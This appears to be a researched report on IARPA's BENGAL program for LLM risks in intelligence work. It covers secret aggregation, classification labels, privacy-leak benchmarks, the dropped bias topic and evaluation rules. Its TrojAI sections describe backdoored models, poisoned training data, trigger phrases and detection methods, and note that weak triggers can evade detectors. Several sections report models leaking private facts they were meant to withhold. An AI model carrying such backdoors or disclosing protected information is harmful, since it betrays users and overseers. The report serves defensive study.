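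IARPA wants software that estimates, from the pattern of a user's queries, how likely the user is to be seeking a particular secret. Analysts routinely combine scattered facts, so their ordinary work can look like such an attempt. If ten of every 10,000 sessions were hostile, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 109 alarms, of which nine would be real. An agency could investigate that many, but blocking all those users would stop a good deal of legitimate work.

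The draft also covers the reverse case, in which a model tries to get sensitive information from its user. An assistant that helps an officer plan a trip might ask for the destination, then the dates, then the number of travelers. The questions are reasonable for planning travel, but the company that runs the assistant could combine the answers into the outline of an operation.

Research on aggregation by LLMs is recent. K-Bench does not cover aggregation because it counts a secret as exposed only if the whole secret appears in one place. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark for risks that build up across an agent's separate sessions.

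### Labels that follow the information

When a model writes from documents with different classifications, somebody has to decide how to classify the result. The standard rule in computer security, called information-flow or taint tracking, labels every input and gives the output the strictest of those labels.

The rule is safe but blocks too much. Suppose an assistant retrieves nine newspaper articles and one Top Secret report, then writes a paragraph about the harvest based entirely on the newspapers. The paragraph becomes Top Secret because the report was among the inputs. If another analyst's assistant uses the paragraph in a longer summary, the summary becomes Top Secret too. Labels can only become stricter, so information published in newspapers gradually becomes unavailable to most of the people who need it.

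*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, proposes passing on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. For example, if the model would write much the same paragraph without the Top Secret report, the report's label can be dropped. The researchers built two versions, one for models that receive documents in the prompt and one for a type of model that looks up similar passages while writing. In tests with an LLM agent, their method did better in more than 85% of cases than asking the model to predict the right label.

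That comparison doesn't show how often the permissive label was too low, which is the error an agency would fear most. Testing one document at a time could cause such errors. If two Top Secret reports contain the same fact, the model can still produce it when either one is removed, so neither report appears to have had any influence and the fact loses its Top Secret label. Testing every combination would prevent this, but ten documents have 1,024 combinations.

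Even perfect labels would not prevent aggregation, in which unclassified facts reveal classified information when combined. All four answers about the airfield are unclassified, so either rule would label a paragraph that combines them as unclassified.

### Tests of disclosure in context

Labels work only if someone has marked the information in advance. Much of what an assistant learns from its user is unmarked, so the assistant has to judge from the situation whether to pass it on. Researchers study this using contextual integrity, an idea about privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a disclosure is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's illness may be discussed with a doctor but not with an employer. The "need to know" rule is similar, except that agencies write it down and enforce it.

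In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with a long-term memory respect such norms. They invented user profiles with more than 100 facts each and gave the models tasks to do for the user, such as writing a letter. Depending on the task, a fact may be essential or inappropriate to share. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which also uses the CIMemories benchmark, gives the example of a loan application, where medical history does not belong.

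Leading models disclosed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld. Models that disclosed fewer of these facts often did so by being less useful. Leaks also accumulated across tasks and repeated runs. GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1% of such facts after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The same prompt exposed different facts on different runs, so a single test without leaks is weak evidence that a model won't leak. Instructions to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because the models then tended to share everything or nothing.

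Training may work better than instructions. *It Takes Two* (2026), which included *CIMemories* among its tests, found that a small Qwen model had leaked about 26% of the protected facts after 48 tasks, but stayed below 5% when trained with a new method. Training can also make leaks more likely. *Privacy Collapse* reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can lead it to volunteer private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An agency that fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose would therefore have to retest it for leaks.

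An assistant that writes to several people at once has a harder task, because every fact it shares must be suitable for all of them. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) presents 562 workplace conversations in which an assistant speaks for one employee and knows private facts about them, such as a health condition. A colleague then asks a legitimate question, for instance about scheduling. A good answer gives the employee's preference ("She would rather not take extra shifts this month") but not the private reason for it.

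The researchers compared replies to the whole group with replies that only the person asking would see. In both cases the instructions said who should not receive the sensitive information.

| Model | Leaks in private replies | Leaks in group replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 27% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 61% |

All seven models except Llama 3.1 leaked more to groups. Existing defenses stopped only some of the leaks and made the answers less useful. The small open models did worst, which is a drawback for organizations that prefer them because they can run on the organization's own computers.

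An intelligence agency has an advantage over the users in these tests because it already has written access lists. Ordinary software can use those lists to decide which documents an assistant may open for each reader, and the assistant can't leak documents it never received. The model's own judgment matters most for information that users type in themselves, and on this evidence it is not good enough to protect the name of a source.

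### Secrets made from unclassified data

BENGAL's teams may not use classified data. For this topic, IARPA required them to propose tests that "credibly simulate" a setting with sensitive information that only some users may see.

When researchers invent a secret, they know exactly what it is and where they put it. They can be sure the model didn't learn it elsewhere, and they can compare the result with a model that never saw it. With a real secret, an auditor might be unable to tell whether the model remembered a document or worked out the answer from public sources.

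But an invented secret may be easier to remove than a real one. TOFU's invented authors exist only in a few pages of text, which a model learns in a short fine-tuning run. Ataee and Triantafillou class TOFU as closer to untraining, and argue that removing a recently added set of facts may require little change to the model, whereas removing a concept spread through its knowledge may require much more. A real informer's reporting could have shaped years of analysts' assessments, all of them in the training data, so a method that works on invented authors might fail to remove what the model learned from the informer.

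Simulated secrets also tend to be simple. Software can score thousands of answers by checking whether each one contains a date of birth. A source's identity is harder to check for, because the choice of a verb or how quickly a report arrived can reveal it, and even experts may disagree about whether a text does so.

Simulating the adversary is also a problem. Whether a sanitized report is safe depends on what the hostile service already knows, and the agencies' best estimates of that are classified, so a university team has to guess. If the team underestimates what the service knows, its software will pass reports that expose people, and if it overestimates, the software will delete nearly everything.

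Declassified files could make the test more realistic. A team might take an old report that the government first released with passages blacked out and later released in full, and treat those passages as the secret. The documents would have the style and structure of real intelligence, and a real censor would have chosen what to hide. However, the full versions are public, so many models have probably been trained on them. A model that filled in a blacked-out name might have memorized it rather than inferred it from the remaining text, so the test would not show whether the censor had left too many clues.

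## Bias and contrasting viewpoints, the topic no longer listed

In 2023 IARPA listed "Biases and induction of diverse analytical perspectives" first among BENGAL's four topics. It wanted software that detects a model's slant, and ways to make a model describe the same event from several points of view. By February 2026 IARPA had removed the topic from the program page without giving a reason.

### What IARPA meant by bias

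In its draft technical description, IARPA defined bias by its effect on the user. A model's output is biased if it promotes or suppresses relevant content in a way that misleads the person reading it. The agency named five types of bias and left the list open. It gave no examples, but these would fit an analyst's work:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | A report opens with an old estimate of 40 ships, and the model stays close to 40 although later documents point to 60 |
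| Demographic | A summary of a protest quotes the students and omits the pensioners who organized it |
| Ideological | The model describes a tax dispute entirely in one party's vocabulary |
| Cultural | The model reads a polite formula in a diplomatic letter as a concession |
| Temporal | The model names a minister who left office after its training data ended |

McKinnon wanted research on misled readers, and he told bidders that the program was not about bias "in the statistical sense", which he loosely explained as overfitting and underfitting. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training data and does badly on new data, while an underfitted one is too simple to capture the real pattern. Statisticians associate overfitting with variance, and normally use "bias" for a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, as with a scale that always reads a kilogram too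 heavy.

The final definition may differ slightly. The contracting notice shows that IARPA revised the technical section of the solicitation on 22 November 2023, a month after the draft. The December fact sheet still described the topic in much the same terms.

When bias is defined by its effect, nobody can find it by examining a text alone. A list of one party's promises is a good answer if the analyst asked for them, but a misleading one if the analyst asked what the election is about. *BAIT* (2026) also considers bias by its effect, as a benchmark that tests whether LLMs can find what biases a reader of news. Its annotators needed several calibration rounds, which shaped the final labeling rules, so the biasing passages were probably not obvious even to people trained to look for them.

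### Slant, unfairness and harm

Most computer scientists who study bias use the word more narrowly, to mean the unequal treatment of groups of people. In an early definition from 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favor of others.

The two definitions overlap, but each covers cases the other doesn't. The model that names a former minister misleads the analyst without treating any group unfairly. A translation tool that makes more mistakes in a minority's dialect treats that group unfairly, but it doesn't mislead an analyst who knows about the weakness and orders a human translation. A method that works under one definition may therefore have no effect under the other.

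Researchers often don't state which definition of bias they are using. Ghosh and Wilson, in *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI published over ten years and found that 155, or 82%, gave no working definition. Most of the 155 noted that biases and stereotypes exist and can do harm, then moved on to a mathematical measure. A 2020 review of 146 papers on language technology had reported the same problem, and its recommendation to define the term clearly has had little visible effect on the field.

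Ghosh and Wilson also counted how many papers covered each kind of identity. Gender appeared in 151, race or ethnicity in 57, age in 39, religion in 36 and nationality in 25. Foreign affairs analysts probably need research on nationality most. Applying findings in real systems was the purpose of BENGAL's turn-key software, but only 20 papers included recommendations for doing so.

These counts cover only part of the field. For two of the four venues they searched, Ghosh and Wilson screened only the first 250 of several thousand results. They also left out papers on biases unrelated to human identity, such as a model's tendency to favor whatever it read most recently. IARPA's cognitive and temporal types fall largely into that group, so the review can't show how well researchers have covered them.

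Ghosh and Wilson use "bias" in its oldest sense, to mean a slant, which can do harm but isn't necessarily bad. On this view a slant is like an opinion, and no developer can remove it completely because everyone who writes or labels training data has opinions. IARPA's definition is a compromise between this neutral sense and the ordinary negative one, because it counts a slant as bias only when it misleads the user. This definition made possible the second half of the topic, in which IARPA wanted models to produce slanted text on purpose.

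### Voicing a hostile ministry's view

McKinnon told bidders that an analyst "greatly benefits" from contrasting perspectives on the same event. Directive 203 already requires an analysis of alternatives, and a model could help write one. IARPA's sample question was "How would a particular group or organization interpret this event?"

Suppose an analyst's own country plans a naval exercise near a disputed strait, and the analyst asks how the foreign ministry on the other side will see it. The model writes:

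> The exercise is a rehearsal for a blockade. It is the latest in a long series of provocations, and we have every right to respond.

Almost every word is slanted. As an answer to "What is this exercise for?" the passage would be propaganda. As an answer to the question the analyst asked, it may be exactly right, and a commander who read it would learn that the other side might respond with force. Now suppose the developer has trained the model to sound balanced, and it writes this instead:

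> The ministry would probably express concern about the exercise and call on all sides to show restraint.

If the ministry does expect a blockade, the second answer is the biased one by IARPA's definition, because it suppresses the most relevant fact and leaves the analyst with a false impression. A detector that looked only for loaded language would flag the first answer instead.

The definition handles this case well only if the question stays attached to the answer. If a colleague copies the first passage into a briefing without its heading, the passage becomes misleading. Software for this purpose would need to label each passage with the viewpoint it represents and keep the label on every copy.

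The word "interpret" in IARPA's question raises a further difficulty, because what a ministry announces can be far from what its officials believe. A ministry that thinks the exercise is routine may still denounce it to please voters at home, and one that seriously fears a blockade may stay quiet while its navy prepares. Models learn mostly from public text, so they will tend to imitate official statements. This makes them much more useful for predicting the ministry's next press release than for predicting what the navy will do.

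A team could test how well the model imitates the ministry's public voice by collecting statements issued after the model's training data ended, asking the model to predict them, and having experts compare the two. Private beliefs are much harder to check, because the best evidence is usually classified and BENGAL's teams can't use it.

#### The analyst's own blind spots

IARPA also suggested using analysts' conversations with models to find the analysts' blind spots, and then generating the viewpoints they had missed. For example, if an analyst's questions about the strait all concerned warships, the software could detect this and describe the exercise as a fishing cooperative or a shipping insurer would see it.

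The model may replace one blind spot with another. *The LLM Effect* (2024) studied experts who used LLMs to sort interviews about India's AI policy into topics. It warned of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion one sees, and called for safeguards against it. The study used few documents and few annotators, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. But as a simple precaution, an agency could have analysts write down their own explanations before they see the model's.

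Another suggestion was to simulate a dialogue between models with different biases and learn from their disagreements. One model might argue for the ministry and another for the navy that planned the exercise. This would work best if the models had different training data. Two copies of one model with different instructions share the same gaps in knowledge. They could argue about the blockade and both overlook that the exercise falls on a religious holiday in the other country.

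### Measuring a model's slant

Measuring bias requires a reference point, and IARPA suggested using a specific collection of texts. Suppose 60% of 1,000 articles about a military exercise describe it as defensive and 40% as a provocation. If a model asked to summarize them gives the defensive view 90% of the space, it has shifted the balance by 30 percentage points. The figure is objective in that anyone can repeat the calculation. But if most of the 400 critical articles copied one ministry statement, the collection is a poor guide to opinion, and a model might be right to give the critical view less space.

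Opinion surveys provide another reference point. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US surveys to nine language models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their measure accounts for how far apart two answers are. Suppose a question has four possible answers, from "very worried" to "not at all worried". A group's answers split 50, 30, 15 and 5%, and the model's probabilities are 5, 15, 30 and 50%. To match the model's distribution, the group's answers would have to move 1.5 steps on average. That is half the maximum of three, so the match is 0.5, where 1 would be perfect.

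By this measure, the gap between the models' opinions and those of the groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models trained with human feedback leaned left. People aged 65 and over were among those whose views the models reflected worst.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) similarly compared answers from five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with national surveys of values. All five models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For an agency that studies the rest of the world, this slant is more serious than a preference for one American party, because analysts are likely to share it and so less likely to notice it.

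A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reliably predict what it writes in a summary. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models gave substantially different answers to political questions when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option. Paraphrasing the questions also changed the answers.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues had models describe about 4,000 political figures and then rate how favorable each description was. The ratings differed between Western and Chinese models, and between English and Chinese answers from the same model. Describing a politician is much closer to what analysts ordinarily ask of a model than answering a survey question is, so these results are better evidence for IARPA's purposes than opinion surveys. The difference between languages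 also fits the results of Waight and colleagues on state-controlled news.

When a model acts as the judge, its ratings may have the slant that the researchers are trying to measure. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, Ko (2026) used an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to help design the questions, run hundreds of queries, analyze the results and draft the paper. Ko acknowledges the risk of biased evaluation when AI systems study themselves. On a subject like Taiwan, the choice of questions is already political, whether a human or an AI makes it.

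A model's stated reasoning doesn't solve this, because it may leave out what influenced the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents an automated pipeline for detecting biases that don't appear in models' stated reasoning. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) assesses cognitive bias in models, a growing area of research. An agency would still have to find out which of these biases change a summary enough to mislead an analyst.

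### Portraits and stereotypes

A model with a strong slant of its own might still imitate other people well. Argyle and colleagues (2023) found encouraging evidence of this in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real American survey respondents, including their age, race and political views, and had it predict how each had voted for president. Its predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. The model can't have memorized the 2020 result, because its training data ended before that election.

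But in the United States, a person's party strongly predicts their vote, so a model needs little insight to predict it. The test also covered the country and language that GPT-3 handled best. Santurkar and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a wider range of questions. When they told models to answer as a member of a group, the answers usually matched that group's a little better, but most of the gap remained.

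Tao and colleagues tried the same remedy for countries, telling the models to answer as an average person born and living in a given place. With the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to the survey results for 71 to 81% of countries and territories, but it did not help for the rest. An analyst who works on one country needs to know whether the instruction helps there, and a worldwide average doesn't show that.

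In *Large Language Models that Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) looked for stereotypes directly by comparing four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Members of a group answered questions as themselves, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and the models answered in the role of a member. For several identities, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' answers.

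Their explanation is that people seldom state their identity when they write. A blind person reviewing a restaurant usually doesn't mention being blind, so the phrase "a blind person" appears more often in text about blind people than in text by them. A model told to respond as "a blind person" therefore draws on other people's descriptions of blind people.

A model can learn a foreign ministry's style from the ministry's signed statements, so the problem is more likely to affect groups that an analyst knows mainly through others, such as a rural militia or a religious minority. Outsiders write most of the text about these groups, and some of those outsiders are their enemies.

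The models' answers also varied less than people's, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. Suppose 60% of the ministry's senior officials think the exercise is a rehearsal for a blockade, 30% think it is routine and 10% think it is a bargaining move. A model that always gives the most common view will answer "blockade" every time. Each answer is the best single guess, but an analyst who asks ten times will conclude that the ministry is united. If the officials who think it is routine prevail, the analyst will be surprised by an outcome that had a substantial chance.

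These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may imitate people better, but greater general ability does not guarantee this, because the problem Wang and colleagues identify comes from who wrote the training text.

### What IARPA changed on the program page

The fact sheet of 19 December 2023 and a copy of the program page stored on 25 February 2026 follow the same outline, and many of the sentences are identical. Apart from the later start date, the new manager and the names of the teams, these are the differences:

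| Part of the text | December 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of LLMs | They have vulnerabilities and "enable malicious behavior"; the risks are "unacceptable" | They have vulnerabilities; the risks are "substantial" |
| Aim of the program | To understand "LLM biases, threats and vulnerabilities" | To understand "LLM threats and vulnerabilities" |
| What the IC's applications must do | Avoid "unwarranted biases and toxic outputs", preserve attribution, contain no errors | Preserve attribution, contain no errors, protect sensitive information, work despite poisoned or corrupted inputs |
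| Topics | Four, with bias first | Three, without bias |

IARPA kept the program's name and its statement of interest in hazardous uses of LLMs by "potentially nefarious actors", and it barely changed the descriptions of the three remaining topics. One of them still refers to extracting reliable information from "biased or incomplete sources". The program's description now mentions bias only in sources, because IARPA removed the references to bias in the model.

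The change came after IARPA had chosen the teams, if a 2024 news report is accurate. *IARPA Advances BENGAL Program* (Hansen, 2024) covered director Rick Muller's announcement that the selection was complete, and it listed all four topics. Hansen may have copied the list from the old fact sheet. But Muller told the audience that IARPA was asking "what do bias effects look like" and how they get into AI models, and in May 2025, well after the selection, he was still talking about skews introduced by training.

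### Why the topic may have gone

The most obvious possible explanation is a change in federal policy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and includes "unconscious bias" among the concepts it objects to. An official who read the order might have decided that a research topic covering "demographic" bias would attract unwelcome attention.

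The timing fits, since the order came between Hansen's article and the stored page, but the order's text gives much less support. It concerns the purchase of LLMs, whereas BENGAL funds research on their failures. It also calls for exceptions for national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used in intelligence activities.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget then issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). This guidance does not apply to those systems, but it encourages agencies to follow it for them as far as practicable. It also exempts work on AI testing methods meant for the public or the government as a whole.

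Much of the 2023 topic would have helped agencies carry out the policy. Agencies that want more assurance about a model may ask the vendor for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political subjects, and someone has to develop those tests. The guidance notes that some comparisons will have to cover several languages. The neutrality principle also permits ideological judgments that the user has prompted, so an analyst could still ask for the hostile ministry's view.

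Critics of the order expect it to create a slant of its own. The Brennan Center (2025) argued that it would require companies to conform to the administration's ideology and would make AI less reliable. Analysts need an independent way to measure slant even if the critics are wrong, because they must check that vendors have complied, and they need it more if the critics are right. The order would therefore explain why IARPA would drop the subject only if officials were avoiding the word "bias", but they left that word in the program's name. No public document connects the order with the change to BENGAL.

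Rieber replaced McKinnon as BENGAL's manager, but the effect of that change on the topic is undocumented. McKinnon wrote the original topics and was still the contact for bidders in early 2024. A new manager can have different priorities, and the page that omits the topic names Rieber, but this shows only that both changes had happened by February 2026. IARPA has published nothing in which Rieber discusses the topic.

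The simplest explanation is that none of the winning projects dealt with bias. IARPA let each team choose one or more topics and never promised to cover all four. If five winning teams had each picked one topic at random, there would be about a 77% chance that at least one topic had no team, and about a 24% chance that the bias topic had none. Real teams don't choose at random, and some cover several topics, but the calculation shows that such a gap needs no special cause.

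Bidders were interested in the topic. Several entries in IARPA's *BENGAL Teaming Summary*, a list that helped organizations find partners in 2023, include "Language Model Biases", including one from a researcher at Columbia. But Adams describes the project that IARPA funded at Columbia as being about hallucination, and the BENGAL-funded paper by Dugan and colleagues at Pennsylvania is about detecting machine-written text.

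The new wording of the requirements also fits this explanation. Attribution and freedom from error match the topic on hallucination, and the two added phrases match the topics on sensitive information and poisoned sources. Every requirement now matches a funded topic, as expected if someone revised the page to describe the work under contract. Both added phrases contain a spelling mistake ("safegaurd" and "poisined"), which suggests a quick edit more than a carefully reviewed policy change.

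This evidence is indirect, and an official who wanted to remove the bias topic for another reason might have made the same edits. It also doesn't show why no bias project won. The proposals may have been weak, or IARPA may have ranked the subject lower when it chose projects. Descriptions of the projects at Carnegie Mellon, IBM and the University of Southern California would directly test the simplest explanation, which is wrong if any of them studies slant in models.

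## How the program tests its results

IARPA has published little about the individual projects, so the best evidence of how it will judge them is the draft rules it gave bidders in October 2023. McKinnon warned that the final solicitation might differ. Under the draft, each team decides what to prove but must follow strict rules for proving it.

### Targets that each team sets

Each team proposes its own task and measures and sets a target value for every milestone. McKinnon told bidders that a good measure is easy to interpret and replicate, lets the team calculate statistical confidence, stays comparable over time, and helps the team decide what to change. A target should allow comparison with the best existing method or another well-justified baseline, and the team has to explain why the target will be hard to reach. IARPA said it would reject proposals that gave its testers no workable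 way to check the results.

These rules let IARPA fund work on very different failures and measure each in a way that suits it, but nobody can rank the teams' results against each other. If one team removes 40% of the invented statements from summaries and another catches 85% of the users trying to piece together a secret, there is no common scale to show which did better, though IARPA may still have to choose between them for phase B.

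Even the results of two teams working on the same topic may be impossible to compare, because a hallucination detector's score depends so much on the task and the model.

IARPA can measure each team against the team's own targets, but this favors teams that set low ones. Teams had to justify their targets in their proposals, which limited how low they could aim. But they wrote those proposals in the winter of 2023–24, and a target that was ambitious then may be easy to reach with 2026 models. IARPA has not said whether the teams have updated their targets.

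### What the testers check

IARPA planned three tests in each 12-month phase. In phase A, preliminary software and a performance report are due in months 4, 7 and 10. Teams should therefore be able to spot a weak idea early enough to change their approach, but they have to report results after four months even if their method needs a year to mature.

The performers test their own systems first. The test and evaluation team, now Los Alamos, then either validates a test at the performer's site or repeats it on its own computers. This protects IARPA against mistakes, exaggeration and software that works only when its author runs it.

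The testing gives less protection against performers choosing data that makes their methods look good, because they supply the datasets, including those the testers use. Repeating a test on the same data shows that the result is reproducible, but not that the method works on data somebody else chose. The draft does not prohibit Los Alamos from adding its own data. Performers must also ensure that they can legally share their datasets with the testers, so where two teams share a topic, Los Alamos could try one team's tool on the other's data, which would provide some of the missing comparison.

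Methods must also work across different LLMs and their versions, so that a tool stays useful when an agency replaces its model. This rule favors "black box" methods, because a method that reads internal activity usually needs refitting for each new model, and an agency can't use it at all on a commercial model whose maker keeps the parameters private. The rule also means that IARPA turns away methods that exploit a peculiarity of one model, even if they would work best on the model an agency uses. The draft sets no minimum number of models, so it is unclear whether success on three closely related ones would count.

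The testers will check that the software is turn-key, and IARPA will consider ease of deployment when it chooses teams for phase B. This makes it less likely that a project will produce only a paper that no agency can use. But preparing software for deployment takes time away from research, and IARPA could choose a mediocre method over a better one because it is easier to install.

The ban on classified data makes it easier for universities to take part and publish their findings. But nobody will know how well the tools work on real intelligence reports until an agency tests them again. This uncertainty isn't limited to the simulated secrets discussed earlier. A hallucination detector that works on news articles may also do worse on terse, heavily abbreviated field reports.

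### The comparison with a virus scanner

IARPA's *BENGAL BAA* (2023), the web page that announced the solicitation, repeats the draft's comparison with virus scanners. In December 2023, IARPA said publicly that the tools would probe LLMs for "nefarious code and applications".

A virus scanner checks a file for known malicious code or for patterns that resemble it, and the result holds for every identical copy of the file. This approach suits hidden triggers, the subject of TrojAI. They are in the model's parameters from the time somebody puts them there, whatever the user asks, so one scan before installation can protect every user. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, hoped that his program's methods would lead to an "anti-virus" system for AI models.

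Even for triggers, the comparison with virus scanning is imperfect. Many computers catch the same virus, so a virus scanner can use a list of known viruses. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report, point out that triggers differ from one model to the next. A scanner for models therefore has to look for a trigger it has no copy of.

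Hallucination depends on the question and the evidence as well as the model, so scanning a model before installation cannot rule it out. Given a satellite image of a shipyard, a model might correctly report that the dry dock is empty. Without the image, the same model, with the same parameters, might answer the same question with an invented launch date. Testing a model beforehand can estimate how often it invents things, which helps an agency choose between models, but a tool that protects the analyst has to check each answer.

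The other topics fall in between. A secret in the parameters is fixed in the model, but whether an answer discloses it depends on who asks and what they already know. Planted training data is also fixed in the model, but software that checks retrieved web pages would resemble an email filter more than a virus scanner. On its current program page, IARPA asks for technologies to "detect, and defeat or mitigate" threats and does not mention a virus scanner.

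Detectors of planted triggers are easier to test fairly than detectors of hallucinations. A tester who plants a trigger knows which models contain it, but testing a hallucination detector often means relying on readers, who disagree about what a source supports.

### TrojAI's shared challenge

IARPA's web page for its TrojAI program describes a model that is meant to distinguish soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. An attacker can easily cause this kind of error. Majurski, Juba and colleagues, who worked on the program's tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe adding a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data, each labeled "speed limit sign".

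The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and divided them into rounds. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added text, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally LLMs. In each round, every team had to estimate the probability that each model contained a trojan. NIST published some of the models for training and withheld the rest. Teams submitted their detectors as containers, packages that include all the software a program needs, and NIST ran them on machines with no internet connection. It posted the scores on a public leaderboard that outsiders could also enter.

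| | TrojAI | BENGAL, under the draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The same for every team in a round | Each team's own |
| Test data | The testers build it and withhold it | The team supplies it |
| Place of the test | NIST's computers | The team's site or the testers' computers |
| Measure | The same for every team | Each team's own |
| Results | Public leaderboard | Reports to IARPA |

NIST decided against sending the test models to the teams and letting them report their results, because researchers could then have examined the models by hand, whereas the aim was a detector that works automatically. BENGAL's option of testing at the performer's site is closer to the arrangement NIST rejected, although Los Alamos has to validate the result.

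#### What the withheld models revealed

In the February 2021 round, a team from Purdue and Rutgers made a poor first attempt, then submitted three detectors that did very well on the published models and badly on the withheld ones, because they had learned the peculiarities of the training set. The team's next detector did worse on the published models but well enough on the withheld ones to pass the round's threshold. If the testers had only repeated the team's results on the published models, they would have preferred one of the three bad detectors.

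NIST also tested detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's detector did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Purdue and Rutgers produced detectors that transferred more widely as the program went on. All these models were image classifiers, and adapting a method from images to language took the teams a lot of further work. BENGAL's generalization rule is narrower because it covers only language models, but these results suggest teams will find it hard to meet.

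A shared measure can also be flawed. In TrojAI, NIST first scored the teams by cross-entropy, which penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one. For a clean model, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), where p is the detector's probability of a trojan. The penalty is 2.3 for a probability of 0.9 and 6.9 for 0.999, although both wrongly indicate a trojan. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities, and learned to cap them. NIST eventually made AUROC the main measure because it doesn't reward such adjustments. The change affected every TrojAI team equally, but a BENGAL team that found a similar flaw in its own measure would have to either keep it or lose the comparison with its earlier results.

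### How well the detectors worked

TrojAI's teams settled on two main approaches. In weight analysis, the software calculates statistics from a model's parameters and compares them with those of models known to be clean or trojaned. This is fast, but it works less well on large models, where a trojan's traces are too faint to stand out. In trigger inversion, the software searches for an input pattern that reliably produces a particular wrong result. This takes far more computation, but it was arguably the more successful approach. Reese and colleagues list its results for 17 rounds, and in 15 of them the best AUROC was at least 0.91. The lowest was 0.71, for models that detect the commands of hijacked computers in network traffic.

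For LLMs, Purdue's team searched for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. In one experiment, the response was "Michael! He is the best!" A model trained to produce that sentence learns to follow the first word with the rest, even after an ordinary prompt. The software tries each item in the model's vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. On 125 models, about half of them with trojans, this method had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods the team adapted. In TrojAI's first LLM round, it scored a perfect 1.00, as did detectors from other teams.

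The perfect scores were partly due to how the testers had built the trojans. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The altered models had seen it so often that they would complete it after the first word, which revealed the trigger. Every trigger in the round also had to work more than 95% of the time.

The testers later tried the four perfect detectors on 12 models with weaker triggers. Their results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weak triggers typically lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05. A weak trigger may still satisfy an attacker, because one that works only one time in five has a 99% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

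In the final report, Reese and colleagues describe perfect scores on LLMs but call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. Differences in the models and triggers help explain this apparent contradiction. The scores came from models with at most 9 billion parameters and fixed phrases as triggers, while the warning is about much larger models and triggers such as an abstract topic or the course of a conversation. Only 194 of the 19,264 models were LLMs, so TrojAI provides much less evidence about BENGAL's subject than its size suggests.

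Removing a trojan was even harder. TrojAI scored removal by "fidelity", which multiplies the share of the trojan's success the repair eliminates by the share of normal accuracy the model keeps. If a trigger works 90% of the time before the repair and 9% after it, and accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. One method reached 0.97 on image classifiers, but the best score on a leaderboard for LLMs was 0.52.

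BENGAL could apply the same idea to hallucination by multiplying the share of invented statements a tool removes by the share of sound inferences it keeps. A filter that deleted everything would then score zero.

### What an alarm is worth

About half of TrojAI's models had trojans. That proportion is sensible for a test but a poor guide to practice, where trojaned models are presumably rare. For example, a scanner might catch 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. If an agency used it to scan 10,000 models, 1% of them trojaned, it would flag 95 of the 100 trojaned models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, would be correct.

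| Share of models that are bad | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The scanner is the same in every row, and its AUROC would be too, because that measure doesn't depend on how common bad models are. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show how many alarms will be false.

The scanner is still useful when only 1% of models are bad. It clears 9,410 models, five of them bad, so the chance that a cleared model is bad falls from one in 100 to about one in 1,900. The agency can concentrate on the 590 flagged models, as long as nobody treats a flag as proof that a model is bad.

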